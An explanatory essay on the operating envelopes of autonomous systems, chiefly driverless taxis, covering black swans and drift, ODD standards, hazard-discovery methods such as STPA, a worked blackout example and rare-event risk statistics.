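# Rare Shocks, Changing Conditions and the Operating Envelopes of Autonomous Systems

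## Operating envelopes and the events that break them

An operating envelope is the set of conditions in which an autonomous system is allowed to operate and its makers expect it to work acceptably. Aircraft designers use the idea for the limits within which a plane is safe to fly. For a driverless taxi, the envelope might cover the mapped streets of one city, day or night, in dry weather or light rain. Developers set these limits because nobody can test a vehicle in every situation it could meet. The limits depend on assumptions about the world, which can fail within minutes, when the power goes out, or over years, as people change how they travel. Developers and regulators therefore have to allow for events nobody has seen and for slow changes in society when they decide where a system may operate.

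### The vocabulary of the envelope

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses its own actions toward a goal with little or no human supervision. In *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems*, Leahy, Asgari and colleagues (2024) distinguish autonomy from automation by how controlled the surroundings are. A robot in an assembly plant may run without help, but the plant strictly controls what the robot encounters, so engineers can predict its decisions. A driverless taxi receives a destination and must work out how to get there among pedestrians, cyclists and drivers whom nobody controls.

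In driving, the envelope is called the operational design domain, or ODD. SAE International, an engineering body, defines it in its J3016 standard as the "operating conditions under which" a driving system "is specifically designed to function". These include restrictions of environment, geography and time of day, as well as road or traffic features that must be present or absent. *How Many Operational Design Domains, Objects, and Events?* (Koopman and Fratrik, 2019) also includes traffic laws, social norms, the freshness of the map, and rare things that the vehicle must still handle, such as toll booths and police stops. This is much broader than the map boundary and list of weather conditions that many people picture. A map boundary can also include unexpectedly difficult roads. For example, a circle drawn around the centre of Pittsburgh could easily include Canton Avenue, a partly cobbled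 street less than four miles from downtown that is so steep that cars slide down it in winter.

The limits depend on what a vehicle can perceive and what it can physically do. In *Defining the operating environment*, guidance from the University of York, Hawkins notes that cameras work poorly in bright, slanting sunlight and that stopping distances change on water or ice. Once a developer has set the limits, Hawkins asks for evidence that the vehicle drives safely within them, detects when conditions fall outside them, and then reaches a safe state. A system's fallback is what it does when it can no longer operate as intended. A driverless taxi must bring itself to a minimal risk condition, a stable state, usually a stop. It may also call on remote assistance, staff who respond to its queries without driving it.

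The ODD is a specification, while the operational domain is the set of conditions the taxi actually meets. If the ODD excludes snow and snow falls during a trip, the operational domain still includes snow.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated context. The York paper *Defining an Effective Context for the Safe Operation of Autonomous Systems* argues that developers can demonstrate safety only in a defined context, and that the definition matters more when no human is there to handle unexpected events. It also acknowledges that defining the context completely may be intractable in an open world. Residual risk is what remains after developers have dealt with every hazard they identified, including the risk from hazards they missed. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman asks whether developers of driverless taxis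 can catch enough rare situations for people to accept the risk from the rest. He thinks this is at least a decade away, if it is possible at all.

Explicit envelopes are less common outside driving. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) proposes ODDs for AI systems in general, arguing that most audits of algorithms examine a system's general properties and ignore the conditions in which it will run.

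### Black swans and perfect storms

The best-known name for an unforeseen event is "black swan", a term from Nassim Taleb, a former trader who writes on probability. Europeans believed that all swans were white until they reached Australia and saw black ones. In *On the Plumage of Birds*, the prologue to his book *The Black Swan*, Taleb gives such an event three attributes. It is an outlier, because "nothing in the past can convincingly point to its possibility". It has an extreme impact. And people explain it afterwards as though they could have predicted it.

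Taleb adds in a footnote that a black swan is "not an objective phenomenon". The attacks of September 11, 2001 were a black swan for the victims but not for the attackers. Surprise also helped to cause them. He argues that if the airlines had thought the risk plausible a day earlier, they would have fitted locked, bulletproof cockpit doors. He advises making plans robust to error, since better prediction will not solve the problem.

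If an event is a black swan only relative to an observer, engineers have to ask whose knowledge counts. *Resolving Confusion of Unknowns in Autonomous Vehicles* (Madala and Do, 2021) separates the engineers' knowledge from that of the vehicle and of each machine-learning model inside it. Engineers know what snow is, but if they left it out of training because the region rarely has any, a snowfall is still unfamiliar to the vehicle. The reverse can also happen, when a model responds correctly to a situation its engineers never imagined.

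Terje Aven, a Norwegian risk researcher, builds the observer into the definition. For Aven (2015), in *Implications of black swans to the foundations and practice of risk assessment and management*, a black swan is a surprising extreme event relative to someone's knowledge or beliefs, and it comes in three kinds:

- **Unknown to everyone.** A new type of virus would qualify.
- **Known to others but not to the analysts.** Koopman mentions students who race across a busy road from their buses just before university classes begin. Local people expect this. A developer in another state may have no idea of it.
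- **Known to the analysts but judged to have a negligible probability.** The omitted snow belongs here, if it leads to serious harm.

The term "unknown knowns" has different meanings in different papers, so plain descriptions are safer than the label. Aven uses it for events that only other people knew about. Madala and Do apply it to an agent that has the relevant knowledge and fails to use it, such as a vehicle that relies on its cameras over its lidar (a laser sensor) and ignores a pedestrian whom the lidar detected. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (2026), a paper on robots in critical infrastructure, uses it for things that people know to exist but fail to recognise as risks.

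AI researchers have also defined black swans mathematically. *Position: AI Safety Must Embrace an Antifragile Perspective* (2025) compares a model of the real environment, consisting of its states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards, with the agent's own model of that environment. For a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that looks nearly optimal in the agent's model, the robustness gap, Δ(t), is the difference between the policy's value in that model and its value in the real environment. A black swan occurs when this gap becomes large at some time t. This definition identifies the problem as a mismatch between the agent's model and the real environment. It is broader than Taleb's, because a mismatch that the engineers knew about and left uncorrected could produce the same gap.

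Elisabeth Paté-Cornell, a professor of engineering risk analysis at Stanford, thinks true black swans are extremely rare. In *How 'black swans' and 'perfect storms' become lame excuses for bad risk management* (2012), a release from her university, she gives the AIDS virus as one of very few examples. Far more disasters resemble a perfect storm, in which several forces combine to do more damage than they would separately. The combination is rare, but people have observed each component before and how they affect one another, so an analyst can estimate its probability in advance.

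Such estimates go wrong because of the links between components. Suppose the traffic lights, the mobile network and the remote assistance centre each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing in any given hour. If the failures were independent, all three would coincide in one hour out of a billion. If a single power cut causes all three, they coincide about as often as such power cuts happen.

In *On "Black Swans" and "Perfect Storms"*, Paté-Cornell (2012) uses perfect storms to represent chance variation (aleatory uncertainty) and black swans to represent lack of knowledge (epistemic uncertainty).

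Two invented taxi routes illustrate the difference. On the river route, long experience has shown that one trip in a million ends in a collision. On the hill route, engineers are 90 per cent confident that the taxi never collides, but they see a 10 per cent chance that a hidden flaw causes a collision on one trip in 100,000. On both routes, the probability of a collision on a single trip is one in a million, so the expected number over a million trips is one. Over those million trips, however, the river route will probably have no collisions, one or two, while the hill route will have either none or roughly ten. Engineers can find out whether the hill route has the flaw by testing more, but no amount of testing will let them predict which river trip will end in a collision.

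Bayesian probability, which expresses degrees of belief, combines both sorts of uncertainty in one number. Paté-Cornell notes that a decision-maker may also want to be "ambiguity averse", preferring known odds to unknown ones. A regulator who allowed the river route but held back the hill route would be acting on that preference. The single number covers only the possibilities that somebody has listed. *Unknowns, Black Swans and the risk/uncertainty distinction* points out that nobody can assign a probability to a possibility no one has imagined.

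### Shocks and drift

An envelope can fail even when the system works exactly as it did when it was approved. This happens in a contextual shock, when a change in the surroundings (infrastructure, weather, behaviour or law) makes assumptions behind the envelope false. "Contextual shock" is a descriptive label, not a standardised term. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* similarly argues that the most consequential weaknesses of AI in critical infrastructure arise less from outright malfunction than from designs that fail to anticipate surprise.

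Drift is gradual change in the inputs a system receives or in the right response to them. If cargo bikes slowly replace delivery vans, the taxi's inputs drift. The right response drifts if a city's drivers begin to treat a flashing signal differently, even though the signal looks the same. Leahy and colleagues add that an autonomous system can change its own environment. For instance, pedestrians who learn that driverless taxis always yield might start stepping out in front of them.

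People often notice slow change before they understand it. *Emerging risk* (Flage and Aven, 2015) reserves the term "emerging risk" for such known unknowns and distinguishes them from black swans, which come as a surprise. For example, people can see that electric scooters are spreading before they can tell how the scooters will affect collision rates.

A developer learns more by asking whether people knew about that type of event, how fast it arrived and how many units it reached than by asking whether it was a black swan.

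| Event | Was the type known? | Speed | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| A road worker holds a stop sign by hand, just round a bend | Yes, though this combination may be missing from the training data | Seconds | One taxi |
| Snow falls in a city that rarely has any | Yes, but developers thought it too unlikely to train for | Hours | Every taxi in the city |
| The power fails across a city, as in the San Francisco blackout | Yes | Seconds to minutes | Every taxi in the area, and possibly their remote assistance |
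| A pandemic empties the streets | Yes | Weeks | Fleets in many countries |
| A new kind of small electric vehicle spreads | Not when the developer wrote the envelope | Years | Every fleet, city by city |

The pandemic counts as known because the World Health Organization warned in 2019 that "the world is not prepared", as the Global Association of Risk Professionals notes in *Swans, Rhinos and Elephants Are Animating Risk Debates*. In Koopman's stop sign example, a taxi should stop at a sign on a fixed post and then go, but if a worker is holding the sign, it must wait until the worker turns it round. The post, the worker and the sign are all familiar, and only their combination changes the correct behaviour.

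How quickly conditions change determines who can respond. Staff have years to revise an envelope as scooters spread, but when a taxi meets the road worker, only its own software and perhaps a remote assistant can respond. The number of vehicles affected also matters. A common-cause shock, a single event that affects many units of a fleet simultaneously, can overwhelm a fallback that works well for one vehicle, because many taxis need help at the same time.

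### The dispute over the term "black swan"

Paté-Cornell complains that industry and government have used both metaphors as excuses to wait for an accident before managing a risk. Her main case is the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, where a tsunami led to a meltdown in March 2011. According to *Thinking the unthinkable* (2021), the plant's operator, TEPCO, considered an event of that size beyond regular expectations. But earthquakes in 869 and 1611 had produced similar waves, and Paté-Cornell says the plant's designers ignored them.

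Other engineers share the suspicion. Engineering X's *Beyond the boundaries*, from a safety programme of the Royal Academy of Engineering, finds that supposed unknown unknowns are "all too often" problems that some people had seen but decision-makers had not acted on. Koopman similarly says that driverless-car companies use the phrase "edge case" to deflect embarrassing news. *There is no such thing as a black swan process incident*, by Amyotte, Margeson and colleagues, makes the strongest claim, that warning signs always precede incidents in process industries such as chemicals.

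There is some reason to doubt that "always". Investigators look for warnings after an accident and tend to find them, but nobody counts the similar signs that led to nothing. This resembles the retrospective explanation that Taleb describes. Amyotte and colleagues also exempt cases where "knowledge deficiencies exist", which are the cases Aven's definition covers. Finally, driverless taxis have a much shorter record of accidents to learn from than the chemical industry does.

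Some risk researchers would keep "black swan" for events unknown to everyone, because they think the wider definition encourages poor risk management. Aven replies that his three kinds need separate treatment because they call for different measures. A taxi developer, for example, can get local knowledge from police officers, bus drivers and residents, and can have an outside reviewer challenge the assumptions behind a probability that the analysts called negligible. The only protection it can provide against an event unknown to everyone is a fallback that works without a diagnosis. Paté-Cornell's remedies, which overlap with these, are to watch for precursors and near misses, reinforce the system, and prepare a response. The Norwegian oil and gas industry has even adopted the term to encourage vigilance, and the preface to Offshore Norge's *Black Swans* urges companies to detect the swans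 "in time".

ISO 21448, a safety standard for road vehicles, sorts scenarios by whether engineers know of them and whether they are hazardous, and it aims to shrink both the known and unknown hazardous groups. Madala and Do observe that nobody can identify all the unknowns, so safety standards concentrate on showing that unknowns are rare and on learning from them as they occur. Paté-Cornell's objection is convincing against a company that excuses an accident afterwards as a "black swan", but much less so against a developer who asks beforehand what others might know.

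### How an event defeats an envelope

A taxi can leave its envelope without detecting it. For example, the ODD may correctly exclude flooded streets, but the software may class the water on one as wet asphalt. Koopman regards detecting such departures as a huge technical challenge, because machine learning tends to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations, and a taxi that does not detect a problem will not call for remote assistance. Detection alone would not be enough. Leahy and colleagues give the example of a monitor that registers weakening brakes but cannot determine whether the vehicle should brake earlier, keep to easier roads or stop altogether.

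The envelope's description of the world can also be wrong. A developer may have included a street because the map showed it as one-way, and the city may since have opened it to two-way traffic. Or the developer may have left out a condition that matters. Hawkins warns that such a condition may escape the whole assurance process and lead to unanticipated hazards. The taxi checks the street against its description and finds nothing wrong. Leahy and colleagues call for methods that can distinguish this failure from a simple departure from the envelope. Engineers already have out-of-distribution detection, which flags inputs unlike the training data, and monitors that check requirements while a system runs, but neither was designed to recognise that a model no longer reflects the world.

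Lastly, staying inside the envelope may no longer ensure safety even when every written condition holds and the taxi perceives them all correctly. For example, a safety case might have assumed that cyclists travel at 20 kilometres an hour, but electric bikes have since raised the usual speed in the city to 35. The streets, weather and hours still match the ODD, and a detector for unfamiliar objects is unlikely to flag the change because cyclists were always part of the envelope. But the argument that those conditions make the taxi safe no longer holds. Leahy and colleagues suggest that an autonomous system should itself assess how far such changes have weakened its original verification, and alert its users. Ideally, they would also have it run new tests to update that verification, though the updating process would itself need to be verified.

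## Writing an operating envelope and finding the assumptions behind it

Developers write roads, weather and traffic into a taxi's operating envelope, but the assumptions that make those conditions safe often stay in the safety case or in an engineer's head. The envelope might not mention the usual speed of cyclists, for example. To find these assumptions, engineers have to ask what else must be true for the system to work in the listed conditions.

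### Attributes, values and rules

An ODD consists of attributes, such as rainfall or lane width, and the values the developer permits for each. ISO 34503 (ISO, 2023) divides the attributes into three groups. Scenery covers fixed features, including roads, junctions and traffic lights. Environmental conditions include weather, airborne particles, light and the vehicle's data connections. Dynamic elements are the other road users and the vehicle itself.

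ISO drew on PAS 1883, a taxonomy that the British standards body BSI published in 2020. BSI's *Operational design domain* (2025) presents the new edition of PAS 1883 as a guide to applying the international standard. According to the scope in BSI's *PAS 1883 Operational design domain*, the guide gives detailed examples of how to describe wind and rain that vary over space and time. A taxi fleet needs such descriptions when a storm covers half a city.

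These lists are for roads. *Comprehensive Multi-Environment Operational Design Domain Taxonomy for Intelligent Systems Safety Design* (Al-Shareefy, Butler and Hoang, 2024) merged the published road taxonomies and found that they lacked what a drone would need, such as classes of airspace and the risk of bird strikes.

A computer cannot check for "heavy rain" until someone defines it in numbers. ASAM, an association of carmakers, suppliers and research institutes that standardises development tools, gave examples of numerical rules in a concept paper. One rule defines rain as heavy when it falls at more than 5 millimetres an hour in drops over 1 millimetre across. Another allows the vehicle to travel at up to 80 kilometres an hour, but no faster than 40 in heavy fog. The rules must place every situation either inside or outside the ODD. ASAM (2025) released the finished standard, OpenODD 1.0,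 in April 2025. It lets developers write an ODD as a spreadsheet or a structured text file and convert between the two.

Rules in this form let a developer compare a vehicle with a city. ISO calls the conditions in which a system will have to work the target operational domain. In ASAM's example, the city has fog, snow and dense traffic moving at up to 60 km/h, and it bans lorries. The vehicle can drive itself at up to 50 km/h in sun or rain and in light or medium traffic, but it cannot handle cyclists. The city's description does not mention cyclists, but it rules out only lorries, so the developer has to expect cyclists too. The vehicle therefore fails on traffic density, cyclists, fog and snow. Its lower top speed is acceptable if it can cope with faster traffic around it.

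Koopman and Fratrik's checklist also covers conditions that are harder to measure, such as communication delays and temporary traffic rules during a hurricane evacuation. They keep separate lists for the objects and events a vehicle must respond to, the manoeuvres it makes, and the faults it may develop. The separate lists matter because their entries can occur together. A left turn, a wet road and a dirty sensor may each be acceptable alone, but the developer also needs to know whether the vehicle can safely turn left on a wet road with a dirty sensor.

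The York paper *Defining an Effective Context for the Safe Operation of Autonomous Systems* recommends starting with a rough description rather than a full list, because most of the detail in a full list may turn out to be irrelevant to safety. The description has three parts. The domain model covers what the system will encounter, the autonomous capabilities are what it can sense, understand, decide and do, and the operating scenarios are the tasks and events it will go through. Engineers draft all three, run a safety analysis across them, and add detail only where the analysis shows it is needed. They repeat the process after every design decision, such as the choice of a camera.

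The York engineers tried this on a robot that delivers packages around an office. Their first domain model contained little more than rooms, corridors, doors, stairs and a lift, and it barred the robot from the stairs and toilets. After choosing sensors, they tested them on three objects they expected to be hard to detect: a cardboard box, an office chair on five castors and a transparent container. No single sensor detected all three in every kind of light, so the engineers had to model light levels in detail. At 11 lux or below, which is very dim, a failure of the infrared camera together with the lighting could leave the robot effectively blind.

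They also recommend monitoring the effect that matters, which is often easier to measure than its cause. Rain is a concern because it can cover a sensor or make the ground slippery, and engineers can measure both directly. Monitoring the effect also helps in unfamiliar events, since a sensor covered in volcanic ash would trigger the same monitor as one covered in rain.

The scheme keeps the envelope short, but it relies on the safety analysts to notice what is missing. If they overlook a hazard, nobody adds the detail that would have revealed it. The engineers demonstrated the scheme on only one application, using models they built by hand.

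### Forbidding what is not listed or allowing what is not excluded

A developer must also decide how to treat a condition that the ODD does not mention. A restrictive definition forbids whatever it does not list, while a permissive one allows whatever it does not exclude. ASAM explains the difference with a blank ODD, for which the developer has chosen a standard set of attributes but written no rules. The vehicle may not drive anywhere if the definition is restrictive, but if it is permissive, the vehicle may drive in every condition in the set, including lanes 1.5 metres wide, which are too narrow for an ordinary car.

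The choice matters most when something new appears that is missing from the ODD's attributes. Suppose a company begins sending knee-high delivery robots along the road, and the ODD covers only cars, bicycles and pedestrians. The robots are clearly outside a restrictive ODD, which fits the SAE definition, because nobody "specifically designed" the taxi to deal with them. With a permissive ODD, it is unclear whether the taxi may drive among them. Connected Places Catapult's *Design considerations for ODD ontology* (2021), in a passage that ASAM quotes, supports restrictive definitions for such cases. ASAM recommends a restrictive definition overall, with individual rules that can include or exclude particular conditions.

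This settles what the document means, but the taxi still has to detect the robot. *Expecting the Unexpected* (Marron, Limonad and colleagues, 2020) counts an object as unexpected if the system has no representation of that kind of thing, or has one but cannot match the object to it at the time. The paper points out that software which must assign every object to a known class may misclassify an unexpected one or discard it. A taxi that misclassifies the delivery robot as a dog will keep driving as though it were still inside its ODD, whichever definition the developer chose.

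Restrictive definitions can also admit untested conditions if their categories are broad. ASAM's rules for a category apply to everything beneath it, so a developer who permits "vehicles" permits every type of vehicle in the set. If engineers later file a new kind of electric cart under "vehicles", the restrictive ODD admits it even if no one has tested the taxi near one. Narrow categories avoid this, but the taxi then leaves its ODD more often. Each exit requires a fallback, such as stopping, and a stopped taxi can itself be a hazard.

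### Why every envelope is incomplete

ISO accepts that no practical ODD will cover everything where a system operates, so it asks for an objective boundary and a fallback for when the vehicle crosses it.

Marron and colleagues give several reasons why engineers cannot predict every event. People will invent things after the system is in use. Developers leave out unlikely events to save time and money. Successful products spread to places their developers do not know, and attackers look for whatever the developers failed to prepare for. Finally, there are too many combinations of conditions to test. Twenty conditions that can each be present or absent produce more than a million combinations.

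An ODD can still be complete in a limited sense. ASAM asks that it place every attribute in the chosen set inside or outside the boundary, which software can check. An ODD could pass this check and still omit the condition that causes an accident, because no software can check whether the set contains everything that matters.

*On Specifying for Trustworthiness* (Abeywickrama, Bennaceur and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of how an obvious assumption can be left out. Engineers require that a warehouse robot never hit a wall, and they give this requirement to a synthesiser, a program that tries to build a controller guaranteed to satisfy it. With no information about walls, the program has to allow for the worst case, in which a wall moves and hits the robot, so it reports that no controller can meet the requirement. Once the engineers add the assumption that walls do not move, a solution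 becomes possible.

Written as logic, the original requirement was G, "the robot and the walls never collide". The new one is "if A, then G", where A is "walls do not move". The robot can satisfy the new requirement only because it does not rule out collisions when A is false. If the warehouse later installs sliding partitions, the proof remains correct, but the robot may hit one.

The synthesiser's failure exposed the gap. A person given the same instruction would assume that walls stay still and never think to write it down. Abeywickrama and colleagues observe that common sense lets people cope with such gaps. Reviewers also fill them in without noticing, so an incomplete envelope can look complete to everyone who reviews it.

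Assumptions about people are harder to state than assumptions about walls. The UK Highway Code asks drivers not to pull out in a way that makes another driver slow down. To turn this into a requirement for an autonomous taxi, engineers must assume limits on what the other driver might do. If they assume that nobody accelerates sharply towards a junction, the requirement becomes manageable, but it can fail when an impatient driver does exactly that.

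### The four areas of ISO 21448

ISO 21448 deals with hazards that can arise even when nothing has broken, such as when low sun blinds a working camera. It divides scenarios into four areas, numbered 1 to 4, shown here with invented examples.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1: the taxi stops at a red light on a clear day | Area 2: low sun hides the red light from the camera |
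| Unknown | Area 4: an unfamiliar sculpture stands beside the road | Area 3: a new glass building reflects a green light towards the taxi, and nobody has noticed |

Engineers try to shrink area 3 by finding such scenarios before they cause harm. Once somebody discovers the reflection, the scenario moves to area 2. The taxi is no safer, but engineers can now work on the problem. They might change the software to compare the position of a detected light with the map. If tests show that this works, the scenario moves to area 1. A growing list of known hazards can therefore be a sign of progress if the developer goes on to deal with them.

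The developer could also exclude the street from the ODD. Excluding low sun, though, works only if the taxi detects it early enough to stop safely. That may be an easier problem than driving safely in low sun.

Nobody can count the scenarios in area 3, because they are unknown. Developers also cannot assume that a scenario stays in the area they assigned it to. For example, overtaking a bicycle can move from area 1 to area 3 as electric bikes spread, if nobody rechecks it.

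### Methods for finding unlisted events

**Hazard analysis with STPA.** Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). Analysts start with the losses they want to prevent and define the hazards that could lead to them. Then they use a description of who or what controls the system to draw its control structure, including the commands and the feedback that each controller receives. For every command, they ask whether it could be dangerous to give it, to leave it out, to give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long. Finally, they list the scenarios in which each dangerous case could come about and write safety requirements to prevent them.

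A remote assistant might correctly approve the command "cross the junction", but the approval could reach the taxi twenty seconds late, after another car has entered. An analyst who looked only for failed components could miss this problem because nothing has broken.

STPA depends on the diagram. If the analysts leave out the company that supplies electricity to the traffic lights, they are less likely to think of a power cut. *AIC-Based Unforeseen Emergent Scenarios (Black Swan Events) Discovery Method for Autonomous Systems* (Al-Shareefy, Butler and Hoang, 2024) similarly argues that STAMP, the accident model behind STPA, needs comprehensive modelling and may overlook interactions with users or surroundings that lie outside the control structure. The paper promotes its own method, however, and STPA analysts do ask about outside disturbances in the last step.

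Al-Shareefy, Butler and Hoang, of the University of Southampton, cite a food delivery robot that rolled through a crime scene in Los Angeles in 2022 after a cameraman lifted the police tape for it. The designers might have planned for people who obstruct the robot, but here a person helped it do the wrong thing.

The method starts with a requirement and a model of how the system and its surroundings interact. The analyst breaks the requirement into single interactions, each with a source, a target and an action. There are three types of action. The source may control the target directly, influence it through something else, or "appreciate" it, which means coping with something it cannot change, as a drone copes with wind. The effect may be supportive, obstructive or neutral. The analyst then imagines four changes to every interaction: a different type, the opposite direction, a different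 effect, and all three at once. Each change should suggest one scenario.

They applied the method to a security drone that patrols a railway and must turn its camera away from laser attacks. In the original interaction, the camera detects the laser and can do nothing about it. When they changed the interaction's type from appreciation to control, they imagined a coated lens that reflects the beam. When they reversed its direction, they imagined an attacker who detects the camera and adapts to the drone's defences.

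The second result is a plausible threat. The first is closer to a design idea, and the analyst must still work out the danger, such as a reflected beam dazzling a train driver. The number of scenarios is also a problem. That single requirement produced five interactions and therefore twenty scenarios. At the same rate, an analyst would have to read 4,000 scenarios for a system with 200 requirements. Al-Shareefy and colleagues acknowledge that large numbers of scenarios are a limitation, and that the method relies on an accurate model and on interactions the analyst has already defined.

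**Exploration exercises.** Marron and colleagues suggest simpler techniques that need only a description of the system and people willing to question it. Engineers can talk to local experts, study well-known failures of similar systems, or challenge colleagues to make the system fail. They can also imagine the system in a harder environment. For example, they might imagine a car designed for a quiet suburb driving down a medieval alley full of tourists. Some of what they learn will also apply when the suburb holds a street party.

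One less familiar suggestion is to look for parts of a simulation that seem too tidy. If every simulated pedestrian walks in much the same way, engineers should ask what the car would do about a street juggler or a drunken fight outside a bar, even if the simulator cannot show either. Another is to imagine drafting a legal contract about the system's behaviour, because contracts use broad terms to cover situations that nobody has listed.

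These exercises produce questions and situations to consider in ordinary design work. They require few resources, but their results depend on who takes part. A group of software engineers, for example, may list dozens of sensor problems but never mention the annual marathon.

**Assumption-based planning** is a method that RAND, an American research institute, developed for military planning. It starts from an existing plan, and an operating envelope can serve as one. Planners look for the assumptions the plan depends on most and ask which could fail during its lifetime. For each vulnerable assumption, they choose signposts, which are early signs that it may be failing. They also choose shaping actions, which help keep the assumption true, and hedging actions, which prepare for its failure.

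The share of electric bikes sold in the city could be a signpost for the speed of cyclists. The developer might support a speed limit on cycle lanes as a shaping action, and could design the taxi for cyclists at 40 kilometres an hour as a hedge. The method suits slow social change better than STPA does, because planners using it ask directly what might stop being true in five years. But they must first recognise an assumption as an assumption, and they can miss "walls do not move" as easily as engineers can.

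**Scenario planning.** Planners begin with the outside world and come to the envelope later. They list forces such as energy prices, laws and travel habits, and often pick two that are both important and uncertain. Combining two outcomes of each gives four possible futures. The planners describe each one and ask how the system would perform in it. A taxi developer might combine cheap or expensive electricity with strict or loose rules for small electric vehicles. The choice of forces limits what the exercise can reveal. A group may also discard a future because it sounds implausible, which excludes the sort of event that Aven's third kind of black swan describes.

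**Language models.** Engineers can also give a language model the text of an ODD, along with maps or crash reports, and ask for situations that could cause trouble. A second step turns the descriptions into code for a driving simulator, and engineers discard impossible or repetitive ones. This produces many scenarios quickly, but whether they make good tests depends on the simulation and coverage methods.

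A language model learns from what people have written, so it will probably be most useful for suggesting events that others knew about but the developer did not, such as the students who run from their buses in Koopman's example. It is less likely to suggest events that nobody has described, and it may miss local habits that people never write about. Engineers can give the model the questions from another method. The Southampton prompts would be easy to adapt because Al-Shareefy and colleagues modelled them on "chain-of-thought" prompting, a technique for making language models reason in steps.

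### Evidence that the methods work

There is little evidence that any of these methods identifies events that later occur. Marron and colleagues list their techniques without evaluating them. Al-Shareefy and colleagues report one case study of their own and do not compare its scenarios with later incidents.

STPA has somewhat better support. In the *STPA Handbook* (2018), Leveson and John Thomas describe comparisons between STPA and older methods. In some, the system had already had an accident unknown to the analysts, and only STPA found the cause. This is more persuasive than an example the analysts chose themselves, but it is reported by the method's proponents. Because the accidents had already happened, the comparisons show that STPA can find a real cause but don't show how often it does so before an accident.

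Shortly before the 1973 oil crisis, planners at Shell described a future in which the price of oil rose sharply, a famous success for scenario planning. But companies rarely publicise the scenarios that never came about, so one success is weak evidence that the method is reliable.

In a fair test, each team would give its list of scenarios to an outsider before the fleet starts work, and the outsider would compare the lists with the incidents of the next few years. The outsider would have to account for the lists' length, because a list of 4,000 scenarios will contain some correct ones by luck, and a developer can prepare for only a few of them. For language models, only events after the training data ends should count, because a model that "predicts" a past blackout may have been trained on reports of it.

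Without such a test, a developer has good reason to combine methods with different starting points. STPA starts from commands and feedback, scenario planning from society, and assumption-based planning from the envelope itself.

### A worked example: "urban streets with traffic signals"

Suppose the ODD of a driverless taxi includes the line "urban streets with traffic signals". ISO classes traffic lights as scenery, and a street still has them when the power fails. The line is still literally true when every signal is dark, so even a restrictive definition would not put the taxi outside its ODD.

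The developer can find the assumptions by asking what has to be true for the taxi to cross a signalled junction safely. The signals need electricity. If one fails, the taxi can ask remote assistance what to do, but only if the mobile network works and somebody is free to answer. Other drivers have to behave predictably at the junction, and a taxi that can't proceed needs somewhere to stop. These conditions may all hold when a single signal breaks.

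The assumption that failures stay isolated is easy to overlook because it concerns many junctions at the same time. A fleet of 300 taxis might have ten remote assistants, each of whom takes 30 seconds to answer a question. When one signal fails, three taxis might ask for help, and all of them get an answer within half a minute. If the whole city loses power and all 300 ask at once, the last taxi waits 15 minutes, a delay that a test at one junction without power would never reveal.

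The published taxonomies help only in part. The merged taxonomy from Al-Shareefy and colleagues has separate entries for traffic control devices, obstructions to communication and remote fleet management, but its top two levels have no entry for the electricity supply that connects them. The developer has to write that connection as a separate rule.

A developer can turn each assumption into a limit on where or how the taxi operates, a monitor that detects when the assumption has failed, or a test of what happens when it fails. The responses below are examples, and a real developer would choose its own numbers.

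| Hidden assumption | What the developer could do |
|---|---|
| The signals have power | Test the taxi at dark junctions, with human drivers arriving from other directions |
| Signals fail one at a time | Monitor how many dark signals each taxi meets, and treat two in a row as a sign of a wider power cut |
| Staff can answer within seconds | Limit the fleet to a size that the staff can handle if every taxi asks at once, or require taxis to cross dark junctions without asking |
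| The mobile network works | Test what a taxi does when it loses its connection halfway through a question |
| Other drivers treat a dark signal as a stop sign | Monitor what drivers really do at dark signals, and revise the taxi's behaviour if it no longer fits |
| A working signal decides who may go | Test a police officer who waves traffic through a red light |
| A taxi that gives up can stop safely | Limit routes to streets where a stopped taxi would not block fire engines or trams |

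These responses also depend on assumptions. A monitor that gets the state of every signal from the city's traffic centre would be more informative than a taxi counting dark junctions, but the same power cut could shut down the centre or the link to it. The taxi's own count does not depend on either, but a taxi that has passed only one dark signal cannot yet distinguish a broken bulb from a blackout like the one in San Francisco.

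A strict limit can also make matters worse. If the developer rewrites the line as "urban streets with working traffic signals", a power cut puts every taxi near a dark signal outside its ODD at once. If the fallback is to stop immediately, the junctions would fill with stationary taxis. A better rule would let a taxi cross dark junctions slowly until it reached a place to park, and would stop it from taking new passengers. The developer would then have to show that the taxi can cross those junctions safely without help, an ability the original line let the developer leave untested.

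## Estimating the risk from events that have never been seen

After defining an operating envelope, a developer must estimate how much harm the taxis will cause inside it. The developer can count scraped bumpers, which are common, but deaths are so rare that a fleet may drive for years without one. Statisticians can estimate the risk of such rare events in several ways, all of which depend on assumptions about future driving.

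### The rule of three

The simplest case is a fleet that has driven n miles without a harmful event. Suppose such events occur independently at a constant average rate of λ per mile. The number of events in n miles then follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of seeing none is e^(−λn). That chance is 5 per cent when λn is about 3, because −ln(0.05) = 2.996. A fleet with a rate above 3/n would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of recording no events, so statisticians take 3/n as the 95 per cent upper bound on the rate. After 30 million miles without a death, for example, the bound is one death per 10 million miles.

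ISO 21448 contains a general version of this formula. The required distance is −ln(α)/A, where A is the highest acceptable rate and α is the highest chance the tester will accept of passing a system with a rate above A. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) points out that such a test limits how often an unacceptable system passes by luck, but does not measure how good the system is. A fleet that passes might have a true rate just under the bound or a thousand times lower.

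In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report, Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to driverless cars. Americans suffered 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95 per cent confidence that its rate was no higher, a driverless fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years. To estimate the death rate to within 20 per cent, the fleet would have to drive until it had caused about 96 deaths. At the human rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles and 400 years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before selling them. At the time, Google's fleet of 55 cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in six years.

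The required distance also depends on the chosen confidence level. Betschinske and colleagues report that an example in ISO 21448 uses 67 per cent, which would reduce the 275 million miles to about 100 million. At 99 per cent, it would be more than 420 million miles.

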